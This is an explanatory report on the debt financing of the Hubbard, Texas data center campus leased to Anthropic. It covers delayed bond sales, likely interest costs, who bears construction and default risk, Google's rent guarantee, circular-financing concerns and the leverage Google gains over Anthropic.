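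The fall in AI shares came too late to explain why the banks shelved the September bond sale. The Nasdaq Composite, which is dominated by technology companies, reached a record in October. The Next Web reported that the index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below that record. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A slump of that size would make a large bond sale harder in the winter.

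Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about AI financing and about whether the Democrats' midterm gains would slow data center construction. Some of the weakness in AI debt may therefore reflect the same local opposition that led Abbott to act.

Investors were still funding Anthropic's expansion, as the October chip financing and the November share sale showed. But Hubbard's bondholders would depend on an unfinished campus whose power plant lacks most of its permits. Buyers of Anthropic's shares, by contrast, own part of a business with rapidly growing revenue, and chips can go to another site if one campus is late.

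The September order was probably the immediate reason for the postponement, if the sale was still on schedule then. But a pause that ended in mid-November would have justified a delay of only a few months, so it doesn't explain the talk of spreading the sales over a year. The longer schedule makes more sense if the banks doubted that investors would buy $5 billion to $7 billion of these bonds at once at a price Nexus could afford.

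### What would the bonds cost?

In June 2026, Cipher, the bitcoin miner with a Google-backed lease in Texas, sold bonds yielding 6.25%, and Applied Digital, another data center developer, sold bonds yielding 7%. As a first estimate, annual interest at those rates on $6 billion, the middle of the range planned for Hubbard, would be $375 million to $420 million.

Nexus would probably have to pay more than either company. Both already had sites in operation and sold their bonds before Texas paused anything and AI shares fell. Investors would probably also want a premium for the on-site power plant, as they did on Meta's Project Walleye, although the size of that premium isn't public. Meta is one of the world's most profitable companies, so a similar project with Anthropic as the tenant could face a larger premium, at least until Google's guarantee begins.

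The 8.5% that investors wanted on the unguaranteed part of the TPU deal may be closer to the upper end. At that rate, $6 billion of bonds would cost $510 million a year in interest, $90 million more than at 7%.

In the earlier invented example, the owners would have no income if the interest rate on all the senior debt rose even from 7% to 8%. About $148 million a year would remain after payments to the senior lenders, slightly less than the interest on the HoldCo loan.

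Nexus and its owners, who reportedly will include Google, therefore have good reason to wait for a better price. Smaller sales could help, because investors wouldn't have to buy so much new debt at once. Later bonds would also carry less construction risk. By the fall of 2027, the first building should be almost finished, and buyers could inspect a working engine plant instead of relying on a schedule.

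Waiting also costs Nexus money, because it has to keep paying interest on whatever it has drawn from the bridge loan. The rate on such loans often rises the longer the borrower takes to replace them. Meanwhile, the banks' capital stays tied up. The loan's rate and due date aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how long Nexus can afford to wait.

### Where things stood in early December

By early December there was no public sign of a new sale date or a credit rating for Nexus. TCEQ was free to approve the turbines again, but that permit was still pending in mid-November.

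ERCOT planned to send its full findings to the Public Utility Commission on 10 December, and the commission was due to discuss them a week later. The findings concern proposed projects that would use the grid, so they may not mention Hubbard. They could still influence the rules that legislators write for all data centers.

The greater risk to the bond sale comes in January, when Hinojosa takes office and the legislature convenes. During the campaign she promised to keep data center approvals paused until legislators pass new laws. A regular session in Texas can last 140 days, so a new pause could run until about June and stop the turbine permit again.

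That gives the banks a reason to sell some bonds before the new governor takes office. But the bond market is usually quiet in the second half of December, and buyers would know that another pause might be only weeks away. If the banks wait until the session ends, investors will know what the new laws require, and the first building will be within about five months of its registered completion date.

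## Who loses if the campus is late or Anthropic cannot pay?

Until the campus opens, Nexus's owners and lenders carry nearly all the risk. After that, Google would reportedly take the first loss, up to an undisclosed limit, if Anthropic stopped paying.

Like Hubbard, a campus in Michigan has four buildings, four leases and about the same amount of senior debt, but its tenant is Oracle. The rating agency KBRA (2026) rated the Michigan campus's $14 billion of notes BBB, which is investment grade. Hubbard's bonds will probably get a junk rating, and the contract terms explain much of the difference.

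### If construction or the power plant runs late

The cost of a delay depends on how much Nexus has borrowed by then. This example assumes the worst case:

- **Debt:** Nexus has drawn the full $15 billion from the banks.
- **Interest:** The rate is 7%, or $1.05 billion a year.
- **Income:** No building has opened, so Anthropic pays no rent and Google's guarantee hasn't started.

A six-month delay would then add about $525 million in interest. The 7% rate is an assumption, but similar projects have paid close to that. Cipher's Texas notes paid 7.125%, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion secured notes at 'BB-'* (2025). 董 reports that in the fall of 2026 the bitcoin miner CleanSpark had to pay 7.875% and sell its bonds at a discount, even though Meta will use the building.

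Nexus would pay first, out of any money it had set aside. Its credit line of about $1 billion could cover almost a year of interest if Nexus hadn't already spent it on something else. After that, Nexus would need more money from its owners or its lenders.

If the banks added the $525 million to the debt, repaying it over 15 years would cost about $58 million a year. In the earlier invented example, the owners kept $94 million a year, so they would be left with $36 million. A full year's delay would raise the repayments to $115 million a year, leaving the owners with nothing and Eagle Point's group about $21 million short of its annual interest. The banks would still get everything they were owed, provided Anthropic moved in.

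The most important term is when rent starts. In Michigan, Oracle must pay from a fixed date and can't end its leases if delivery is late. At Hubbard, Anthropic's rent presumably starts only when it can use the buildings. Anubhav Arora of Fitch told Bloomberg that investors focus on which big company guarantees a lease and overlook this difference, according to a report reposted by iTiger. Fitch gave its highest score for such a project to one where Oracle pays from a fixed date, although Oracle's finances are weaker than Google's.

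Two projects that Google backs show the same effect. At River Bend, Hut 8's campus in Louisiana, Google's promise stays in force even if construction is seriously delayed. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that S&P and Fitch rated River Bend's debt BBB minus, the lowest investment grade. Fitch rated the debt of Meridian Arc, Fluidstack's project in Indiana, BB, which is below investment grade. Clifford Chance expects a junk rating when the tenant has no credit rating, or when a big technology company's support is capped or starts only when rent payments begin. Hubbard probably meets all these conditions.

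Delays are common enough to take seriously. Oracle delayed some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labor and materials, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2025). Moody's Ratings' *Data Centers* (2026) warns that many projects on fast schedules could finish late, even if they have experienced builders and order equipment early.

Hubbard's first building has a fairly relaxed schedule of almost 22 months. Meridian Arc's builders have 9.5 months to get the first hall of its first building ready for the tenant's equipment, according to New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project*. The power plant is the bigger worry at Hubbard because Nexus still lacks the permit for its turbines, whereas the developers in Michigan had all their key permits before they sold the notes.

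If the turbines were the only part of the project running late, the approved engines could probably run one building. A quarter of the estimated $1.7 billion annual rent, or $425 million, would cover about 40% of the annual interest on fully drawn debt. Nexus would have to cover the remaining interest while up to three finished buildings had no power.

Lenders would be safer if Anthropic had to pay for those buildings anyway. Moody's reports that some tenants now accept a building as complete before it has power, to speed up construction. Oracle recently tested a similar promise in New Mexico. Because power was late, it sent its landlord a force majeure notice, claiming that events outside its control excused it from its obligations. 董 reports that people familiar with the loan believe Oracle still owes its rent. Anthropic may have refused such a term at Hubbard, since Nexus is responsible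 for the power plant as well as the buildings.

The worst outcome for lenders would be Anthropic leaving because of a delay. Cleary Gottlieb warns that delays can give a tenant the right to end its lease, in which case the guarantee might never take effect. Moody's says tenants have so far generally preferred to accept late buildings because space is scarce. It expects this to change once supply catches up with demand, which it thinks will take several years in most markets.

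### If the campus costs more than planned

A 10% overrun on the $16 billion budget would be $1.6 billion. The builder would pay first if it had agreed to a maximum price. Otherwise the project's reserves would cover the overrun, and then its owners would pay.

The Michigan project has a maximum price and a reserve of about 12.4% of its budget. The same share at Hubbard would be about $2 billion, and the reported credit line is half that, though there may be other reserves. The Michigan developer also gave a limited guarantee from its parent company. No comparable promise from Nexus's backers is public.

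Meridian Arc has no maximum price, and its two owners have each guaranteed only $100 million toward finishing it. But its lease lets the owners recover overruns through higher rent, up to $18 million per megawatt of computing load. The budget is about $14.4 million per megawatt, so if the cap applies to the total cost, the project could go almost 25% over budget before the owners had to absorb the excess.

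If Hubbard had a similar clause, Anthropic would pay for the $1.6 billion overrun. Spread over 15 years at 7% interest, the overrun would add about $176 million a year to the rent, or roughly 10%. The lenders would benefit only if Anthropic could afford the increase, because a capped guarantee might not rise with the rent.

Without such a clause, Nexus's owners would have to find the money, and it isn't clear that they could. New lenders would probably demand to be repaid before Eagle Point's group. The banks might lend more, because an unfinished campus would be poor security for what they had already lent. Google wouldn't owe anything under its guarantee. As a part-owner, it might be asked for about $320 million, its 20% share, but investors can often refuse and accept a smaller stake.

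### If Anthropic stops paying after the campus opens

This is the case that Google's guarantee is meant to cover. In the invented example, the campus has $158 million a month left after running costs. Suppose that Google covers the running costs and the senior debt payments but nothing more, which fits the claim relayed by 第一财经 that it promised only the minimum the banks needed. One missed payment would then work its way through the deal like this:

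1. Anthropic misses a month's rent and power charges, and any grace period in the contracts runs out.
2. The project company asks Google to pay. Google covers the running costs and $137 million for the senior lenders.
3. The banks, or the bondholders who have replaced them, get their full $137 million.
4. Eagle Point's group gets none of the $13 million it is due.
5. The owners lose the remaining $8 million, including Google's share.
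6. Google tries to recover what it paid from Anthropic, alongside Anthropic's other creditors.

If the guarantee covered the full rent instead, Eagle Point's group and the owners would also receive their money, and Google would bear the whole loss. The limit on the guarantee therefore matters most to Eagle Point. The banks probably made sure the limit was high enough for them.

Google's guarantee would be even more valuable if Anthropic went bankrupt. US law lets a bankrupt tenant walk away from a lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to between one and three years' worth. At Hubbard, that claim would be roughly $1.7 billion to $5.1 billion, compared with $15 billion of senior debt, and Nexus might recover only part of the claim. The limit generally doesn't protect a solvent guarantor, so Google would still be bound by its guarantee.

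If Google took over the lease to limit its losses, it might also be able to keep the chips already there. Someone else owns them, but would be losing rent too and would have good reason to make a deal.

### Would another tenant come?

Lenders can argue that they don't depend on Anthropic alone, because other companies would want the space, and today there is good evidence for this. S&P Global's *More Power, Less Cushion* (2026) found that North American data center capacity grew 19% a year in 2024 and 2025 while the share in use rose. Moody's reports that large leases in northern Virginia, the world's biggest data center market, cost $130 to $190 per kilowatt a month in 2025, up from $110 to $150 a year earlier.

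When Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans in March to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, Meta began considering the site, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). This is weaker evidence about a finished building designed for Google's chips, because a new tenant could still have redesigned the planned expansion and Nvidia helped arrange the talks.

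Hubbard should be easier to fill than a truly remote site because it is close to Dallas, one of the country's main data center markets. But a new tenant would have to accept power from a private gas plant with no grid connection. Arora told New Project Media that remote sites built only for AI training are harder to fill if demand weakens. Moody's also expects the huge new campuses far from cities to have fewer other uses, although it says distance may matter less as technology improves.

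The new tenant would also have to pay almost as much as Anthropic. KBRA expects the Michigan campus to earn an average of 1.14 times its debt payments, close to the 1.15 in the invented example. At 1.14, a fall of just over 12% in income after running costs would leave too little to pay the senior lenders in full. The estimated rent at Hubbard is about $167 per kilowatt a month, so a new lease at $130, the bottom of the northern Virginia range, would bring in 22% less. Even a full-price tenant might need a year to move in, and the senior lenders would be due about $1.65 billion during that time.

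Why Anthropic failed would matter even more. A competitor that had taken Anthropic's customers might need the buildings, but Hubbard would have to compete for tenants with the many other sites Anthropic was leaving. An industry-wide slump would be worse, and S&P Global warns that a slowdown in AI demand could now hit many data center operators at once.

Cleary Gottlieb cites a more optimistic forecast from Morgan Stanley, which expects other companies to take up any excess computing capacity. Morgan Stanley also leads the banks at Hubbard, so it has a stake in the forecast being right.

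The argument is strongest for the next few years, when Moody's expects space to stay scarce. But the first building won't open until late 2027, and the lenders may need 15 years of rent. Today's shortage is weak evidence of demand for the campus in the mid-2030s.

### What is the gas plant worth without a tenant?

The Hubbard power plant has no connection to the public grid, so it can't sell electricity to other customers if its main buyer fails. Getting a connection could take years, and the plant would then have to compete at market prices. Anthropic's departure could therefore cut off the income from the plant as well as from the buildings.

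The engines and turbines have some resale value because they are scarce, but a buyer would pay only for the machines, not for their foundations, pipes and installation. If lenders recovered half of the plant's illustrative $3.2 billion cost, they would get $1.6 billion, about 11% of the senior debt.

Even that could be optimistic in a slump, because data center developers are among the main buyers of these machines. Moody's notes that developers usually build more on-site power than they need, so other failed projects could have spare equipment to sell too.

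### If the lease or guarantee ends before the debt does

If the $15 billion were repaid over 20 years but Anthropic's leases lasted only 15 years, about $5.8 billion would still be owed when the leases ended. Nexus would then need a new lease to repay the rest, and Anthropic could use that need to bargain for a lower rent.

Lenders increasingly avoid this risk. According to Moody's, more new projects are designed to repay all their construction debt during the first lease term. Clifford Chance says rating agencies give little or no credit for extensions that the tenant can decline. The Michigan notes don't rely on a renewal. It isn't known whether Hubbard's debt does, because the lease lengths and repayment schedule aren't public.

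High-yield bonds create an earlier deadline because many last only about five years, including those for Google-backed Abernathy. Borrowers often repay most of the debt when it comes due by selling new bonds. If investors refused to buy the new bonds, Nexus could default even while Anthropic was paying rent on time. Google's guarantee, as reported, wouldn't cover that default.

The guarantee could also run out during a long default. The next table assumes that Anthropic stops paying on the first day, no new tenant replaces it, and Google covers only the payments on $15 billion of debt over 15 years. The guarantee limits in the table are hypothetical.

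| Limit on Google's guarantee | Years of senior debt payments covered | Debt left when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | About 3 | $13.1 billion |
| $10 billion | About 6 | $10.7 billion |
| $15 billion | About 9 | $7.9 billion |

A later default would be much less dangerous. With three years of payments left, a $5 billion limit would cover them all. But the limit may have shrunk by then, because Alphabet's exposure under these contracts falls as tenants pay.

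### Who bears which risk?

Hill County has not lent money to the project or guaranteed any of its debt, so local taxpayers don't owe anything if it fails. The county could lose expected tax income, between $6.4 million and $64 million a year in the earlier illustration. In Texas, unpaid property tax generally takes priority over a mortgage, so the county would be paid before the banks. But an empty campus would have a lower taxable value, and the county has no tax agreement that could require Nexus to finish or clear the site.

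| Party | Late opening | Cost overrun | Anthropic stops paying after opening | Lease or guarantee ends before the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | Pays the extra interest first | Pays first, unless the builder or Anthropic must | Loses its income | Could lose the campus |
| Eagle Point's group | Loses next | May fall behind new lenders | Unpaid unless Google covers more than the senior debt | Likely to lose whatever it is still owed |
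| Banks or bondholders | Lose if the delay is very long or Anthropic leaves | May have to lend more | Protected up to Google's limit | Depend on a new tenant or new lenders |
| Google | Its stake loses value | Its stake loses value | Pays first, up to its limit | Owes nothing more, but its stake loses value |
| Anthropic | Goes without capacity or buys it at a higher price | May pay more rent | Owes Google and Nexus, and may lose the site | Can leave or bargain for lower rent |
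| Local taxpayers | Receive tax income later | Little direct effect | May receive less tax | May receive less tax |

Several of these answers depend on terms that aren't public. If Anthropic's rent starts on a fixed date, Anthropic would bear much of the cost of a delay. If Anthropic can end the lease because the campus is late, a delay could threaten most of the $15 billion, not just some of the owners' income. Clifford Chance advises landlords to allow early exits only in extreme cases and to charge a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. A promise from one of Nexus's backers to finish the campus would also protect lenders from overruns, if that backer had enough money.

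Some of these terms may become public if Nexus gets a credit rating. KBRA's announcement for the Michigan notes disclosed when rent starts, whether the tenant can leave over a delay and how large the reserve is.

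## Is the financing circular, and does it give Google power over Anthropic?

Part of Anthropic's financing is circular. Google invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend several times as much on computing from Google. The Hubbard loans are less circular, because banks and private lenders supply the money and Anthropic will pay its rent to Nexus. Google's guarantee gives it some leverage over Anthropic, though probably less than it already has as a supplier.

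### Google's roles

| Role | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Shareholder | Up to $40 billion of planned investment in 2026, on top of an earlier stake |
| Chip supplier | TPUs, developed with Broadcom |
| Cloud provider | A contract worth at least $121.3 billion |
| Guarantor | Anthropic's rent and power payments at Hubbard |
| Prospective part-owner | About 20% of the Hubbard project |
| Competitor | Google's own Gemini models |

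Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also customers of Anthropic, as Forlini notes, and they sell its models to others. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Google's share of that revenue isn't public.

### How much money has moved?

In April 2026 Google committed to invest $10 billion in cash in Anthropic immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion. It would invest another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic published the contracts in October. Rijo reports that Google can tie the $30 billion to revenue targets, but Anthropic blacked out the targets.

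Google could also buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public, and doing so would reduce the financing it still had to offer. It bought shares in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google and six other suppliers had bought $26.0 billion of shares at the public price of $83. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Google's purchase at about $10 billion and says the purchase cut the remaining conditional financing from $20 billion to $10 billion.

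Those figures account for $30 billion of the original $40 billion. Anthropic probably drew the other $10 billion between April and October, which would explain why the conditional part had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion.

| Payment | Already paid | Promised or conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Google's investment in Anthropic since April 2026 | About $20 billion, and probably $30 billion | $10 billion, subject to conditions |
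| Anthropic's cloud contract with Google | No separate figure published | At least $121.3 billion in total, from April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic's further TPU computing, 2028 to 2031 | None reported | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion |
| Google's guarantee at Hubbard | None | Rent and power payments if Anthropic defaults, up to an undisclosed limit |

Sean calculates that the cloud minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. The total minimum is about three times Google's planned $40 billion investment, so even if Anthropic spent the whole investment on Google's cloud, it would need to find the other two thirds of the minimum elsewhere.

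Outsiders can't easily check how much of the contract Anthropic has paid. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Google's filings report the contract only as part of a much larger total for all cloud customers.

### The argument about circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer, who then spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, if Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spent it on Google's cloud, Google would record $10 billion of sales and still own the shares, although no outside money had come in.

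Critics argue that such deals make demand look stronger than it is. Investors may pay more for Google's shares, and banks may lend more for data centers, because of sales that Google funded itself. Anthropic's rising valuation adds to the effect, because Alphabet can report gains on its Anthropic shares as profit before selling any of them. Shares bought at April's $350 billion valuation were worth well over three times as much at the IPO, even allowing for the new shares sold since.

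They also worry that the companies would fail together. Around 2001, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lost billions of dollars they had lent to young phone companies to buy their equipment. When the phone companies went bankrupt, the equipment makers lost those customers too.

Defenders reply that suppliers have long financed buyers without such disasters. Car makers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers help airlines buy planes. This generally works if the buyer has enough income of its own, which many of the telecom startups lacked.

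Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. On those figures, it has used about $10 billion of its investors' money, and customers have paid for most of the rest of its spending.

Anthropic also pays extra for short-term computing, which it would be unlikely to do if it bought computing mainly because its suppliers had given it the money. This is good evidence that the demand is real, at least for now.

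The terms of Google's investment also support the defenders' case. Part of the money depends on Anthropic's revenue, so that part should arrive only after customers have started paying. By Rijo's account, Amazon's funding depends instead on units of computing capacity, which looks more circular. But Google's condition also means that Anthropic might not get the money in a slump, when it would need it most.

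The reply about outside customers has two weaknesses. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from the cloud companies, and nobody has published how much. Most of Anthropic's bills are still to come, and its current revenue doesn't show that customers will pay enough to cover them.

The worry about the companies failing together is harder to answer. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic. If it still held that much at the IPO, the stake was worth about $210 billion. A $15 billion guarantee at Hubbard, which is probably a high estimate, would be about 7% of that. If Anthropic collapsed, Google would lose far more on its shares than on the campus, and it would also lose a cloud customer worth at least $16.5 billion a year.

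### Where does Hubbard's money go?

| Payment | Who pays | Who receives it | What Google gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction loans | Banks and Eagle Point's group | Nexus, then its builders and equipment makers | A building for its chips |
| Rent | Anthropic | Nexus, then mostly its lenders | A share of what is left for the owners |
| Power charges | Anthropic | Nexus's power plant and its gas suppliers | A share of what is left for the owners |
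| Chip leases | Anthropic | The company that owns the chips, which repays its own lenders | Income from TPU sales |

The rent is not strictly circular, because very little of it would return to Google. Most of it would repay Nexus's lenders, and Google would receive only its share of the owners' profit, which could be nothing for years. Google's investment in Anthropic will arguably help pay the rent, since Anthropic keeps its cash in one pool.

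The chips come closer to the definition of circular financing. 第一财经 reported in July that Google would provide both the guarantee and chips for the campus. By the earlier estimates, the chips would cost Anthropic about $7.1 billion a year and the rent $1.7 billion, so roughly four fifths of the combined cost would be for hardware that Google wants to sell.

Google won't receive all of that, because Broadcom takes part of the price. Nobody has published how the two companies divide it. If outside investors buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic, as in Broadcom's June deal, they supply most of the cash up front.

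At Hubbard, then, Google is mainly using its credit to support sales. Similarly, a truck maker that guarantees the rent on a customer's depot presumably expects to sell that customer some trucks, even though it isn't providing the money to buy them. The guarantee could still inflate demand if the campus would not have been built without it, which is possible because Nexus might not have been able to borrow $15 billion on Anthropic's credit alone.

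### The Bank of England's warning

In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt among the threats to the UK financial system, according to Radio Royal. The Bank also mentioned a possible stock market bubble and questioned whether AI companies would make enough money.

Hubbard's debt is complex, combining a bridge loan, a credit line and a HoldCo loan. It is also opaque, because nobody has published the leases or the guarantee.

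The Bank was warning about risks to the whole financial system, which is not evidence that the Hubbard loans will go bad. Google's guarantee makes those loans safer once the campus opens, but this kind of guarantee can make the system more fragile if many lenders rely on it. Once the sites open, a bank with loans to five Google-backed sites depends mostly on Google and, in many cases, Anthropic, even though its risk may seem to be spread among five landlords.

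Alphabet's cash flow is large enough that this may never matter, and it probably wouldn't owe the full amount of its guarantees at once. The Bank's warning applies more strongly to lenders who bear the construction risk, which Google's guarantee reportedly doesn't cover.

### What have competition authorities found?

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained revenue-sharing rights, the right to be consulted on some decisions and, in some cases, exclusive terms. They also found that the AI developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which is circular financing in the strict sense.

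The staff warned that these deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about their competitors. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law. They also did not always identify which company had which terms, so the study is weak evidence about Google in particular.

In November 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation. It found that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers.

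In November 2024, as part of its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked only for advance notice of future AI investments.

All of this happened before the $40 billion investment and the Hubbard guarantee. Under UK merger guidance, one company can gain influence over another through financial dependence, even without voting rights. If the CMA looked again, it might therefore ask whether Anthropic could rent data centers without Google's credit, a question whose answer is clearer now than it was in the spring of 2026.

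### What leverage does a guarantor gain?

A guarantor often has a say in changes to the lease. Under US law, a landlord and tenant who make a major change without the guarantor's consent can release the guarantor from its promise. Lenders don't want to lose the guarantee, so either the guarantor agrees in advance to certain changes or the landlord and tenant must ask it each time. If Google has this right at Hubbard, Anthropic might need permission from Google, a competitor, to extend a lease or take more space.

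Google might also have required Anthropic to use TPUs. No report mentions such a condition, but Google would have little reason to guarantee a building full of Nvidia's chips. That requirement would keep Anthropic from freely choosing its hardware later.

A guarantor and part-owner would normally receive reports on the site. Google might learn when each building will open and how much power it uses, which could reveal when Anthropic is training a large model. That would add to what Google can already learn from Anthropic's cloud orders.

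Google would have the most power if Anthropic defaulted on its rent. It could demand repayment from Anthropic and, if the contract follows Alphabet's usual terms, take over the lease. Google, a competitor, would then control computing space that Anthropic had planned to use for years.

Before that, Google probably had the most leverage while the deals were being negotiated. The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was seeking Google's support for its lease payments. At that point, Google could have refused or asked for better terms. Now that it has promised to pay the landlord, it can't simply withdraw because of a dispute with Anthropic, though it can still refuse to back the next campus.

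The cloud contract and the chip supply probably matter more. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average almost ten times the estimated rent at Hubbard. Google also influences how many TPUs Anthropic gets and how soon, at a time when Anthropic can't get enough computing power.

### What limits Google's power?

Google can't outvote Anthropic's founders. The shares it bought in November carry no votes except where the law requires them. According to Anthropic's prospectus, filed that month, a company controlled by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission, can elect a majority of the board. Fortune also reports that a contract caps Google's stake.

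Amazon is an important counterweight to Google. EconoTimes puts Amazon's total investment in Anthropic at $18 billion by the end of June. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Amazon's convertible notes, loans that turn into shares, were worth about $152.8 billion at the IPO price, or about a tenth of the company. Amazon also makes its own AI chips, so if Google demanded too much, Amazon would have the means and a strong reason to offer Anthropic an alternative.

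Anthropic can move work among several companies' chips, but replacing a campus full of TPUs elsewhere would take months or years. Having other suppliers therefore helps Anthropic more when it negotiates new contracts than in a sudden dispute over capacity it already uses.

Google's stake in Anthropic, worth perhaps $210 billion, gives it a reason not to use the Hubbard lease to weaken the company. Doing so might gain Gemini some customers, but it would reduce the value of that stake and might discourage other AI companies from relying on Google's chips.

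Anthropic also needs Google's credit less than it did in July. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from the November share sales. With the cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September, it would have about $249 billion, before subtracting what it has spent since then. It could use some of that money for deposits on future leases. If it also earned an investment-grade credit rating, new landlords might not ask for Google's guarantee, though Hubbard's lenders would have no reason to give up the one they have.
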